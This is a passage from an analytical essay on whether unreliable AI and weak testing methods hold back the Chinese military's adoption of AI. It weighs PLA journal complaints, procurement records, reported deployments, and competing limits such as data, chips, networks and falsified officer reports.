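The studies also overlap. All of Takagi's articles come from the years of PLA Daily that Lim searched, and Wang and colleagues used the newspaper too. Agreement among these three studies may therefore reflect the choices of the same editors. Bresnick's journals are a more independent source.

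Even if Chinese military writers honestly describe unreliability as an obstacle, that doesn't show that it stops the military from using AI. A recent US case shows the difference. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, a report in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, Feng (2026) relays a CNN story about an American analyst who used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report. The chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to board the ship when a closer review caught the error. CNN also reported that officials across the US military and intelligence agencies were still pushing to use AI in nearly every part of their work.

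General complaints about AI are weak evidence that distrust of it is delaying the PLA, because people in every large military write them. To use invented numbers, say an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that distrust is causing delay, and that worried articles would appear with a probability of 95 percent if it is and 90 percent if it isn't. Finding such articles would raise the analyst's estimate to only 31 percent.

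The concerns in Bresnick's list are general, such as that autonomous weapons have reliability problems. An article about a named program that failed its trials and missed its delivery date would be more informative. Suppose the chance of finding such an article is 40 percent if distrust is causing delays and 10 percent if it is not. Finding one would then raise the estimated probability that distrust is causing delays from 30 to 63 percent.

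### Sincere concern or routine criticism?

There are good reasons to take the concern seriously. *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko 2019) uses the PLA's own media as evidence of how the PLA judges itself. In longer testimony to a US congressional commission, Blasko explained that the critical passages sit inside otherwise glowing reports, rarely appear in English, and probably reach the troops through compulsory political training. People who wanted to mislead foreigners would choose a more visible place. Bresnick likewise thought the writers he studied were unlikely to misrepresent the technology on purpose, since they wrote mainly for other Chinese experts. Criticism carries a professional risk, and some of it is quite specific, such as calls for standard data sets for missile tests. The PLA also has reason to be cautious because it is a peacetime army.

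But the PLA criticizes itself on many subjects. Geopolitical Futures' *China's Military Self-Critique* describes a PLA Daily article that celebrated modernization under Xi but found "profound deficiencies" in joint operations, in which the services fight together. Listing shortcomings can show diligence, support a request for funds, or prepare readers for the next reform. Warnings about military AI can also serve as propaganda. Wang and colleagues cite an official PLA social media account that criticized Google for loosening its limits on military use of AI, and a PLA warning to the United States not to open Pandora's box.

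The writers' conclusions also count against the idea that distrust is holding the PLA back. The writers Bresnick studied repeatedly called AI a double-edged sword, but they appeared to favor developing it because it offered the PLA its best chance of winning. He mentions at least one expert who explicitly urged caution in applying it. Takagi likewise found a long list of dangers alongside a continued commitment to AI. He describes one argument that compares AI to the cars that replaced London's 300,000 horses in the early twentieth century. The manure in the streets had seemed an insoluble problem until then, and AI might make the difficulties of present-day warfare irrelevant in the same way. A military that reasons like this could press ahead with AI without first solving its reliability problems.

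Each reading fits a different part of the evidence. The remarks about black boxes and double-edged swords look routine, since writers everywhere make them and they seem to lead to almost nothing. The complaints about testing are more credible because they name specific things China lacked and the people who made them worked close to the problem. But these complaints are also older, so the PLA has had nearly four years to act on them.

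### Unreliable, unproven or untrusted?

The writers complain about all three kinds of shortfall, often in the same article, and rarely say which weapon or program they mean.

| Complaint | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Models fail on unfamiliar or deceptive inputs | Reliability |
| Language models invent facts or flatter their users | Reliability |
| Evaluators lack standards, facilities and a way to cover every scenario | Evidence |
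| Nobody can explain why a system gave its answer | Evidence and trust |
| Officers do not understand AI well enough to use it properly | Trust |
| Only a human can bear responsibility | Trust |

Explainability belongs in two places because evaluators and commanders want explanations for different reasons. An evaluator wants to know whether a target recognizer found the tank by its shape or by the muddy field around it, because the answer would help predict how well it will work in snow. A commander wants a reason he can check before he acts, and perhaps one he can give his superiors afterward. The Chinese military writers in Bresnick's study feared that without explanations people would not trust a system's recommendations, and that soldiers would use such systems badly or not at all.

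The complaints about testing come closest to describing an evidence shortfall, the problem assurance knowledge should help most with. But calling the problem an evidence shortfall assumes that the systems work, and Chinese writers who say they cannot evaluate a system cannot know whether it does. Better tests might clear a backlog of good drones, or they might show that the drones need another five years of development.

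Besides knowledge, the writers say they need data for a standard missile test, sites for unmanned vehicles, and money for trials that several of them already considered too expensive. A foreign handbook would not supply these.

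## What Chinese procurement and deployment show

The PLA's orders, trials and deployments are better evidence of how much unreliability it accepts than its officers' writings, because an army can keep buying a technology that its own journals criticize. Most of the public evidence concerns orders, though, and an order only shows that somebody in the PLA wanted the product.

### Nine thousand requests

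The PLA often publishes a request for proposals when it wants outside companies to bid for a job. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The three CSET researchers used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger set of procurement documents, had the model translate them, and read a large subset by hand. They counted data collection and virtual-reality equipment as AI-related, so not every request is for an AI system.

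The study focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers. In these fields, the PLA asked for software to forecast social unrest from news and social media, recognize submarines by sonar, pick out camouflaged soldiers and put new faces into videos. It also asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many other requests were mundane, such as weather forecasts for ships, translation from Ukrainian, and cameras that recognize faces at the gates of bases.

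Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues infer that many of the projects are experiments and that the PLA may not expect them all to succeed. They think the PLA advertised so openly to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defense industry.

The researchers acknowledge that the requests do not show whether any company delivered a working product, how well it performed, or whether a unit adopted it. They also did not count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. Other analysts will struggle to check the findings, since the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite individual documents.

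### What the PLA bought

Contract awards are one step closer to fielding. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from the same two years. The 2,090 that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so the published contracts are perhaps a thousandth of its military spending. Any spending on AI for missiles and fighters is probably in classified contracts.

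The number of awards rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. State-owned companies won the largest contracts on average, at $747,340, compared with about $170,000 for firms that reported no state ownership. Among those firms, iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, with 20, including one for translating speech and one for an "auxiliary decision-support system". These awards show that the PLA is paying for AI and not only requesting it, although a development contract can end with a prototype that stays in the laboratory.

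The CSET researchers drew a bolder conclusion in *China's AI Arsenal*, a March 2026 article for Foreign Affairs (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026). They wrote that state media may oversell new systems, but that their analysis of procurement requests showed that "the PLA is delivering". Their first example was drone swarms that can identify, track and jointly attack a target, but they described the PLA as developing these swarms, not as having delivered them. A month earlier, the same three researchers had written that they could not tell how far the PLA was succeeding in adopting these technologies.

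Their argument is stronger as a claim about China's method. They wrote that China is trying what is already available rather than waiting for a breakthrough, and betting that small gains will add up. Under that approach, even failed projects would teach the PLA something. They also acknowledged that deploying drones on a contested battlefield takes more than good drones, because an army also has to train operators quickly, plan attacks and avoid destroying its own aircraft.

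### What has reached units

Wang and colleagues at RAND looked for uses of AI that the PLA had reported publicly. They found accounts of units in several regions using AI to manage warehouses and logistics data, and many articles about its use in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, or that lets several machines work together, with no concrete applications or publicized results.

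That finding needs some updating, because the literature they reviewed ended in July 2025 and they mention later evidence. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a drone swarm built by the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution. As Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) describes the broadcast, one soldier could control more than 200 drones, and software assigned the tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. The PLA had discussed controlling dozens of drones from one command post since at least 2020, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). The test suggests progress since then, but a televised demonstration doesn't show how often the swarm fails or whether an ordinary brigade could fly it.

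Target recognition has progressed further. According to SANA, the Syrian state news agency, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (November 2026) that PLA exercises that year included AI that recognized targets and allocated fire among weapons, decision support for commanders, and crewed and uncrewed systems working together. Exercises with troops go beyond conceptual discussion, but an army can try equipment in an exercise years before issuing it.

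China's navy may already have deployed AI at sea for a sensitive use, air defense. On 30 March 2026 an official military website announced that the navy was fitting the frigate *Qinzhou* with an algorithm meant to reveal blind spots during air defense, according to Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ship entered service in 2025 and has drilled in the South China Sea.

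The uncrewed vehicles at Beijing's parade in September 2025 are harder to classify. They included ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly beside piloted aircraft. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said some of the new weapons on display were deployed and others were still in development. A vehicle shown in the parade may therefore not be in service, and even one in service may not be able to choose its own targets.

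Some PLA requests asked for language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which similarly shows demand but not daily use. Those models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have long since overtaken them.

In its most recent annual report on China's military, the Pentagon assesses that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need for "intelligentized" warfare (quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*). Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, dates the report to 23 December 2025.

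| Use | Furthest public evidence by late 2026 | Likely harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse management | Units report using it | Low |
| Education and simulated training | Official media report its use | Low |
| Air-defense aid on a frigate | Installation on one ship | High if the crew depends on it |
| Target recognition and allocation of fire | Exercises | High |
| Swarm of 200 drones | Televised test | High if armed |
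| Language models in units | Requests to buy | Depends on the task |

### Is the PLA working around unreliable AI?

If a lack of assurance were holding the PLA back, we would expect it to work around the problem by requiring human approval, limiting AI to low-stakes uses or putting it in expendable machines.

The requests contain some signs that the PLA wants humans to approve strikes. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon, striking, and assessing the damage. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three, with a few for damage assessment. This could be because the PLA wants software to find ships and officers to decide whether to sink them. It could also be because the PLA put its firing software in classified contracts, or because image recognition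 was the part that commercial firms could sell.

Human approval is also a poor fit for some of the systems the PLA wants. If one soldier has to approve an attack by each of 200 drones and spends ten seconds on each, the last drone waits 33 minutes. The soldier could approve the mission as a whole, but then the software would choose the individual targets. Probasco and colleagues also suggest that the PLA wants decision support partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment. If it distrusted the software too, having those same officers check it would do little to reassure the PLA.

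Low-stakes uses are easy to find. A face-recognition gate that rejects a sergeant delays him only a few minutes, because a guard can let him in. The PLA is also asking for large numbers of small, cheap drones, according to *China's AI Arsenal*. But the Pentagon planned to buy thousands of expendable drones too, and Ukraine buys them by the million. An army with perfectly reliable software would still want drones that cost less than the missiles used against them, and gates that reduce the number of guards it needs.

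Many of the requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. This may help a buyer who can't judge the product to judge the seller instead, since an established company can point to earlier customers. Probasco and colleagues treat the rule mainly as an obstacle to innovative newcomers. It may also just be routine bureaucracy, and the PLA could set it aside. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so a strict three-year rule would have excluded it.

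All of these patterns are compatible with a shortage of assurance, but none would be much less likely without one. A costly workaround would be better evidence. For example, the PLA might pay extra to keep an operator for every drone after its engineers had built software that could fly fifty, or it might buy a more expensive foreign system because it had a combat record. China's long reliance on Russian jet engines was a workaround of this kind, but the public documents don't contain a similar case for military AI.

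### Do the least demanding uses come first?

The order in the table mostly fits the reliability argument. Warehouse software and simulators, which can fail without killing anyone, are reportedly in use, while armed swarms are still in tests. The exceptions are the frigate's algorithm and the AI that allocates fire in exercises. The frigate's algorithm is only a partial exception because it identifies gaps in radar coverage, and its failure leaves the crew no worse off as long as they keep watching the radar themselves.

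Secrecy could produce the same order. Wang and colleagues noticed that Chinese media cover AI in logistics in a depth they rarely give to weapons or tactics. If the PLA had fielded 20 logistics programs and 20 weapons programs, and the press reported 80 percent of the first and 10 percent of the second, a foreign analyst would count 16 logistics programs and 2 weapons programs, and might conclude that logistics was far ahead.

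Commercial supply could also explain the pattern, since factories across China already use AI to manage inventory, while no civilian industry sells software for dividing missiles among targets.

Comparing two commercial uses of AI, warehouse software and self-driving trucks, avoids some of these problems. China has a large market for both, and neither is especially secret in military use. The main difference is that a truck can run someone over. RAND's researchers describe AI in warehouses as something units already report using, but self-driving supply trucks as something the PLA could build by adapting commercial software. This comparison supports the reliability argument more than the contrast between warehouses and swarms does. It still doesn't isolate reliability, because a truck that works on a mapped city street may be useless on a mountain track, and fixing that would take better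 performance and more data as well as proof of reliability.

One group of PLA logistics researchers did name reliability as an obstacle. In an article that Wang and colleagues cite, Tang Xueqin and two co-authors wrote that AI could not yet optimize logistics as they hoped because of problems with the energy supply of machines, the motion control of humanoid robots, and the reliability of AI algorithms. Better test methods might help with the reliability of algorithms, but they would not improve the energy supply.

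### What the PLA pays to test

The PLA's spending on testing is more directly relevant to assurance. McFaul and colleagues' contract data covers test and evaluation technologies, and two of the contracts they name mention verification in their titles.

In the first, Rainbow UAV Technology won a contract to develop a "performance verification index system" and a model for the detection and perception equipment on the Rainbow-4, a large military drone. An index system is a set of measures for judging how well something works, so this contract addresses one of the gaps that Chinese authors had complained about by 2022. But the company also designs and builds the Rainbow drones. If the PLA uses the company's measures to decide whether the equipment passes, a company with an interest in the result will have helped set the standard.

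The second contract was for the "design and verification" of an unnamed model algorithm. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works closely with the PLA, won it in November 2023 for almost $700,000, more than two and a half times the average price in the data. The title doesn't show how much of the money was for verification, or whether "verification" meant rigorous trials or a demonstration at the end of the project.

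Other requests covered narrower kinds of testing. A request for deepfake detection software called for three benchmark datasets along with four detection models. Another called for tools to measure how well encryption performs under stress. The PLA also sometimes specifies error rates or accuracy levels. It asked for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million, and for face recognition that identifies a person turned 60 degrees from the camera with up to 97 percent accuracy.

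The first of these figures is very strict. If it means one error per ten million captures, showing it with 90 percent confidence would take about 23 million captures without an error. A base with 1,000 cameras could collect that many in six months if each recorded about 128 faces a day, but someone would have to know the right answer for every face. The PLA probably copied the number from a manufacturer's brochure. Either way, the people who write these requests know how to ask for reliability as a number, at least for products that commercial suppliers already describe with one.

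None of the targeting and decision-support requests that Probasco and colleagues describe is for a tool that explains why a model reached its conclusion. That is surprising, given how many Chinese military writers have complained about explainability. But Probasco's team was not looking for such tools, and a request for a decision-support system may include an explanation feature that isn't mentioned in the title. PLA institutes may also develop such tools themselves. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 article proposing a platform for sharing equipment test data more widely, which suggests that some researchers see a problem in how the PLA uses the test results it already has.

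The PLA pays for testing, which is some evidence that it lacks adequate evidence of its systems' reliability, but every competent military pays for some testing. To show that assurance was scarcer than other inputs, an analyst would need to know whether spending on it was growing faster than spending on data, networks or computing. The same procurement records could help, since they also include requests for data storage and for American AI chips, which CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) discusses. Counting contracts by purpose would be more informative than citing a few with striking titles.

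### What a six-month deadline means

The short deadlines could be a sign of impatience. Six months leaves little time for trials, so a military that sets such a deadline and sends the product straight to its brigades is accepting a lot of risk. Such a military would not deploy much faster if it knew more about assurance.

But these deadlines are for delivering a product, and fielding it may come much later. The PLA may want a prototype in six months so that it can spend two years finding its flaws. At the average contract price of about $256,000, if only one project in ten works, each working prototype costs about $2.6 million. This is a cheap way to explore many ideas, and an army that is very cautious about fielding can take more risks with prototypes. In that case the PLA might be accumulating prototypes faster than it can evaluate them, and better test methods could help it a lot.

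Some deadlines may be unrelated to risk. The CSET dataset contains many purchases of cameras, gates and translation software, which take any organization a few months to install.

Most of the requests are better described as prototyping, given their small budgets and the absence of major weapons. That does not show that the PLA is cautious, because a reckless army also begins with prototypes. Better evidence would be what the PLA does after prototyping. Military Times quotes Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describing China's official posture on military AI as "cautious". But she was mainly comparing official statements with Western press coverage, and her other evidence was that Chinese academics admit that the PLA cannot yet close the overall gap with the United States.

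Follow-up orders would be better evidence than the deadlines of whether the PLA is cautious or tolerant of risk. If it is cautious, most prototypes should lead to no further orders. The few that succeed should go through a year or more of trials before the first large order, with contracts for test ranges, target vehicles and independent evaluation during that time. If it is tolerant of risk, large orders should come within weeks of delivery, and the buyers should be brigades wanting spare parts and training courses, not research institutes.

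Payment terms would also be useful evidence. Withholding half the price until the system passes a field trial shows that the trial matters, while paying in full on delivery suggests that it doesn't. Accidents could be the most informative evidence. If a swarm injured soldiers in an exercise, grounding it for six months would show that the PLA's reliability threshold is fairly high, while flying it again the following week would show that the threshold is low.

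Analysts cannot see much of this evidence. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract may then receive others by private invitation or without competition. A public website may therefore list the first $200,000 prototype but not the later order for 5,000 copies. If an analyst sees many prototypes and few large orders, the army could be cautious, or it could have stopped publishing its purchases once it found something that works.

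## Data, chips, networks and command as competing constraints

Many prototypes and few large orders could also mean that the PLA is short of something other than reliable systems. Premise 2 requires reliability to be scarcer than data, networks, chips and capable officers, and Chinese military writers complain about all four.

### Data

A target recognizer learns to recognize a tank from thousands of labelled pictures. China has not fought a major war in more than four decades, and some of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied worried that the PLA therefore has no combat data to train intelligent weapons. Exercises provide some data, but they lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a weapon trained on exercise data may behave differently in war. Even combat data can be difficult to use, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to tell what a recording shows.

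The PLA also makes poor use of the data it has. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military keeps some data on paper and seldom digitizes it, which introduces errors and stops other units from training software on it. Other writers complained that the PLA does not keep track of its data and that its services struggle to share it.

These complaints date from 2022 or earlier, but newer sources repeat them. In journals from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found that real-world data was still scarce and poorly integrated. Gaps included data from underwater, where sensors are limited and few datasets exist, and from complex air combat. According to SANA's summary, the US-China commission's November 2026 report also describes Chinese researchers who see a lack of realistic and varied data as an obstacle to recognition by unmanned systems.

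Engineers propose working around the shortage with synthetic data, models with fewer parameters, and transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on a similar problem. These proposals alone are weak evidence of a binding constraint, because researchers everywhere study the same methods. But the PLA is also spending money on the problem. Probasco and colleagues found requests to collect data on underwater noise, salinity and temperature, along with requests for the storage and computing power to use it.

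A data shortage would also explain why warehouse software has reached units before armed swarms, since warehouses produce records every day and there are few records of real swarm attacks. To test whether data or assurance is the limit, an analyst could compare a fairly harmless use that has little data, such as mapping deep-sea temperatures for research, with a dangerous use that has plenty, such as picking a person out of a crowd for a drone to attack. The dangerous use should reach units first if data is the limit, and the harmless one should if assurance is.

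The data shortage probably hurts the attack drone most, though paper records would also hurt logistics software. Assurance knowledge would not supply pictures of enemy tanks, but it would help a little, because researchers want common measurement standards for combining data from different systems.

### Sensors and networks

Good software is of little use with a poor camera or a broken radio link. In an article Bresnick cites, the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese firms make many kinds of sensors, but of much lower quality than the best foreign ones. He was also asking for state funding, so he had a reason to stress the gap. Other writers considered underwater sensors too weak and worried about telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters. Some suggested making up for poor quality with large numbers of sensors.

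The writers complained that military networks have too little bandwidth and too much delay, especially for video, and that data often cannot leave the aircraft or ship that collected it in time to be useful. If 200 drones each send video at 2 megabits per second, they need 400 megabits per second in total, while the enemy is trying to jam them. If each drone instead recognizes targets on board and sends only short text reports at 1 kilobit per second, the swarm needs 0.2 megabits per second.

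Swarms also need links between the drones. With ordinary remote control, 200 drones need 200 links to their operators. If every drone had to connect directly to every other, the swarm would need 19,900 links. Engineers avoid this by connecting each drone only to its neighbors, but then the network has to rearrange itself whenever the enemy shoots down a drone. Communication is harder for underwater vehicles because radio barely penetrates seawater. They can send data by sound, but at 5 kilobits per second a one-megabyte picture takes about 27 minutes.

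The PLA treats networks as a priority. In April 2024 it created an Information Support Force to run its network systems, and in June 2025 it gave the force its own university, with courses in data links and the electromagnetic spectrum. The force came from the breakup of an older organization, so its creation does not prove that spending on networks rose. Probasco and colleagues found requests for networks to connect swarms and for algorithms to counter jamming.

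Assurance knowledge could reduce a military's need for bandwidth. Some of Bresnick's writers wanted more autonomous drones precisely because links are unreliable. A drone that chooses its own target does not need to send video, but it needs more assurance because no human can check its choice. Assurance can substitute for bandwidth in such drones, so help with it is more valuable to a military with bad links. Headquarters software needs both, because proving that it works does little good if reports from the field arrive an hour late.

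### Chips

On 18 November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported that China was trying to evade US export controls to obtain the processors it needs for military AI. The commission found that Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trailed American ones from Nvidia and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes the commission's judgment that the gap in computing power is "substantial" and largely due to the controls. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, adds that PLA-linked buyers sought Nvidia chips from 2019 to 2025 for uses including cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development.

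This search for banned chips suggests that they are scarce, but the publicly known purchases are small. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* covers Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works on military aircraft and missiles. In October 2026 it bought two H200s, among Nvidia's most capable chips, for its management school for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). In January its cybersecurity school had rented servers with eight H200s each under two seven-month contracts worth about 441,000 yuan each.

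If each contract covered one server, the rent was about 10.8 yuan, or $1.50, per chip per hour. At that price, renting a chip nonstop would take about 4.6 years to cost as much as buying one. Training a small target recognizer on eight chips for a week would cost about $2,000 in computing. Price is therefore unlikely to stop a PLA institute from training one, though the institute may not want to put secret data on a rented server.

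Training a large model, by contrast, might take 20,000 chips for three months. That would cost about $66 million at the same rate, and a small reseller could not supply that many chips. The PLA can avoid much of this cost by using models that Chinese companies have already trained. It still needs chips to run them, but a shortage would mainly limit large decision-support systems, because an attack drone uses a small onboard processor and logistics software can run on ordinary computers.

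China's import policy is ambiguous evidence of how much chips limit its military AI. In January 2026 the United States began to allow some H200 exports to China, though not to military users, but according to Reuters, Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. If Beijing thought chips were the main limit, it would have had some reason to let them in, since civilian firms could have passed chips or finished models to the military. But it may have cared more about protecting its own chip industry.

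Chip supply tightened in November. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes new US rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Stan reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed data center chips of the H200's generation to China. If chips are the binding constraint, chip rents should rise and military AI projects should slow over the next year. If rents rise but the projects don't slow, something else is probably limiting them.

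Knowing how to test AI would not give the PLA more chips, though more chips could help with testing, probably not by much for a small drone. If one simulated sortie takes an hour on one chip, simulating the 2,302 sorties needed to show 99.9 percent reliability would cost about $3,500. Building a simulator that resembles real combat would be much harder than paying for the chip time.

### People and command

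The PLA calls its officers' weaknesses the "five incapables". According to Wang and colleagues, this means that many officers struggle to judge a situation independently, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and deal with the unexpected. Decision-support software might help with all five, which is one reason the PLA wants it. But an officer who cannot judge a situation also cannot tell when the software's assessment is wrong, which makes relying on it more dangerous.

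AI adds a training problem. PLA Daily compared AI to a violin, whose sound depends on the player. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote that users must ask AI suitable questions and understand its limits, and that the military must decide who is accountable for the results. Others proposed standard courses, a library of worked examples, and temporary postings to civilian construction projects that use AI. Assurance knowledge would help, since instructors cannot teach a system's limits until somebody has found them, but it would not produce enough instructors.

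Vacancies at the top may also slow decisions. Lim notes that only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission are still filled, one by Xi and one by an officer who spent his career in discipline inspection. By one estimate he cites, barely a fifth of the military's key posts have permanent holders. An acting commander may not want to approve a risky new system if he could be punished for it in the next purge.

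But centralized authority can also speed things up, because one order from Xi may override many hesitant officers. Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the US-China commission found the purges had produced the greatest concentration of military power in China since Mao, while the PLA's buildup continued steadily. This makes it less likely that the purges have paralyzed the PLA, though the evidence covers the armed forces as a whole, so AI projects could still be suffering.

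### False reports

Lim argues that the purges could harm military AI by corrupting its data. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to send only good news up the chain of command. Xi may want AI because he distrusts his officers, but decision-support software relies on what they report, such as readiness assessments, supply figures and personnel records. If those are false, the software learns from the falsehoods and repeats them as if they were objective results.

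The argument applies much less to software that learns from sensors, because an officer's fear for his career does not change how many tanks a camera records. Lim therefore exempts most targeting, image recognition and undersea tracking, so his argument is mainly about headquarters and logistics software. Drones may still have a related problem, because a frightened brigade could record a failed trial as a success.

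Suppose a brigade has 200 trucks and reports that 180 are ready, when only 120 will start. The software approves a plan that needs 150 trucks, and the brigade can move only 80 percent of the load. Evaluators who compare the software's forecast with the brigade's own reports will find no error, because both use the same falsified count. They could find it by arriving without warning and trying to start the trucks.

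That visit would expose the fault, but it would not stop officers from lying in the next report. The evaluator's findings also have to pass through the same chain of command. Automatic engine records could help more because they would bypass the officers who have a reason to lie.

Lim supports the argument with counts of PLA Daily articles. About 340 articles link AI to training data, data quality or related subjects, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Their share of the articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems also rose, from about 1 percent in 2018 to 3 percent in 2025, so growing coverage of AI doesn't fully explain the increase.

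The Chinese term for "data fabrication" appeared six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, about eight times the earlier rate. The counts are small, and the increase may reflect more concern about lying rather than more lying. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", and its newspaper had good reason to publicize them. Lim finds broader terms for false and concealed reporting in 50 to 70 articles a year and describes no similar jump.

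Lim tried several combinations of search terms and found articles in the newspaper about civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation and technical flaws in datasets, but none about how false reports affect military AI. His choice of terms therefore does not seem to explain the gap. He says it is impossible to tell from open sources whether officers have missed the problem or are not allowed to write about it, but his argument does not require that they missed it.

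Lim argues that even if officers do see the problem, the PLA cannot debate it or spread a remedy through its own newspaper. It could still do both in classified reports. Lim gives no example of a Chinese system that produced bad advice because officers had falsified its data, which is the main gap in his argument. The mechanism is plausible, and the new rules show that the leadership worries about false reports, but the size of the effect on AI is unknown.

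### Cause and symptom

A defender of the reliability argument could fairly reply that several of these shortages make systems unreliable, so blaming the PLA's lack of data and blaming unreliability may be two ways of describing the same failure. The writers Bresnick cites made this connection when they warned that models with limited training data would generalize poorly.

The reply may save Premise 2, but it weakens Premise 3. Unreliability is a symptom, and its cure depends on the cause.

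| Cause | What evaluators see | Main cure |
|---|---|---|
| No pictures of tanks in snow | The drone misses tanks in winter | More winter pictures |
| Weak underwater sensors | Software mistakes noise for a submarine | Better sensors |
| Slow links | The headquarters map is an hour old | More bandwidth |
| False readiness reports | Plans fail when units carry them out | Honest or automatic reports |
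| Badly chosen tests | Faults appear only after fielding | Assurance knowledge |

Only in the last row is missing assurance knowledge both the cause of the trouble and the thing that would cure it.

The definition of a shadow price makes the same point. Let F be the number of systems a military fields, R their reliability, C the evaluators' confidence in them, and a the military's assurance knowledge. If knowledge affects fielding only through reliability and confidence, the effect of a little more knowledge is

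dF/da = (∂F/∂R × ∂R/∂a) + (∂F/∂C × ∂C/∂a).

Reliability can matter a great deal to fielding (∂F/∂R is large) even when knowledge does little to improve reliability (∂R/∂a is close to zero). The first term is then small. The second term is positive if better tests show that the systems are good, but it can be negative if the tests show that the systems are worse than evaluators thought.

The drone described earlier succeeds on 99 percent of summer sorties but only 60 percent over snow. An evaluator who knows to test in winter needs few sorties to find the problem, because the chance that the drone gets through ten snow sorties without a failure is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

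Fixing the fault takes much more data. In machine learning, error rates often fall roughly as a power of the amount of training data. Suppose the drone learned from 200 snow pictures and its failure rate over snow halves each time that number quadruples. Cutting the failure rate from 40 to 5 percent takes three halvings, and so 64 times as many pictures, or 12,800. If the military cannot get them, it cannot field the drone for winter use, even though it knows exactly what is wrong.

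But the diagnosis does reduce how much data a military has to collect. A military that knows it lacks pictures of snow can get the missing 12,600 by sending its cameras somewhere snowy. Without the diagnosis, it would have to collect about 1.26 million ordinary pictures to get that many, if only one in 100 shows snow. Assurance knowledge is therefore most useful to a military that can collect new data but does not know which data it needs.

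### Fielding produces data

The constraints also change over time, because systems in use produce data. Wang and colleagues think the best way for the PLA to overcome its data shortage is to deploy AI in exercises or combat. A military that won't field a system until it is reliable may therefore be unable to collect the data it needs to make the system reliable.

If assurance knowledge helps a military out of the trap, its long-run effect could be much larger than its immediate one. Suppose a military has 1,000 hours of useful recordings and needs 20 hours for each drone it fields, so it starts with 50 drones. If each drone adds 10 useful hours a year, the stock of recordings grows by half each year, and after five years it supports about 380 drones. Now suppose better methods cut the requirement to 10 hours per drone. The military starts with 100 drones, its recordings double each year,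 and after five years they support 3,200. An initial advantage of two to one has become more than eight to one. (Real growth would slow down as new recordings repeated old ones and as factories or networks reached their limits.)

The same process can also work without foreign help. A military willing to accept unreliable systems can field them early and learn from their failures, as Ukraine has done with its guidance modules. A cautious military can start with uses where mistakes do little harm, or keep a human in control while the software records what it would have done.

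How much the PLA can learn this way in peacetime depends on the system. Logistics software gets useful data every working day if units report honestly. An attack drone on exercise encounters mostly Chinese vehicles and friendly jammers, so a thousand more flights may yield little data about a real enemy. China may be able to get some of the missing data from Russia. According to SANA, the US-China commission thought the performance of Russian drones in Ukraine could provide important information for developing Chinese equipment. But this data would show how drones fare against Ukrainian forces on land, whereas a war over Taiwan would take place largely at sea.

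## What assurance knowledge would give a rival

China could learn about testing from the United States as well as from Russia's drones. On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was talking about advanced AI models in general, not weapons, and the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect technological cooperation. But some test methods work for both advanced models and weapons software, so it matters whether the rival lacks assurance knowledge and could absorb it (Premise 5).

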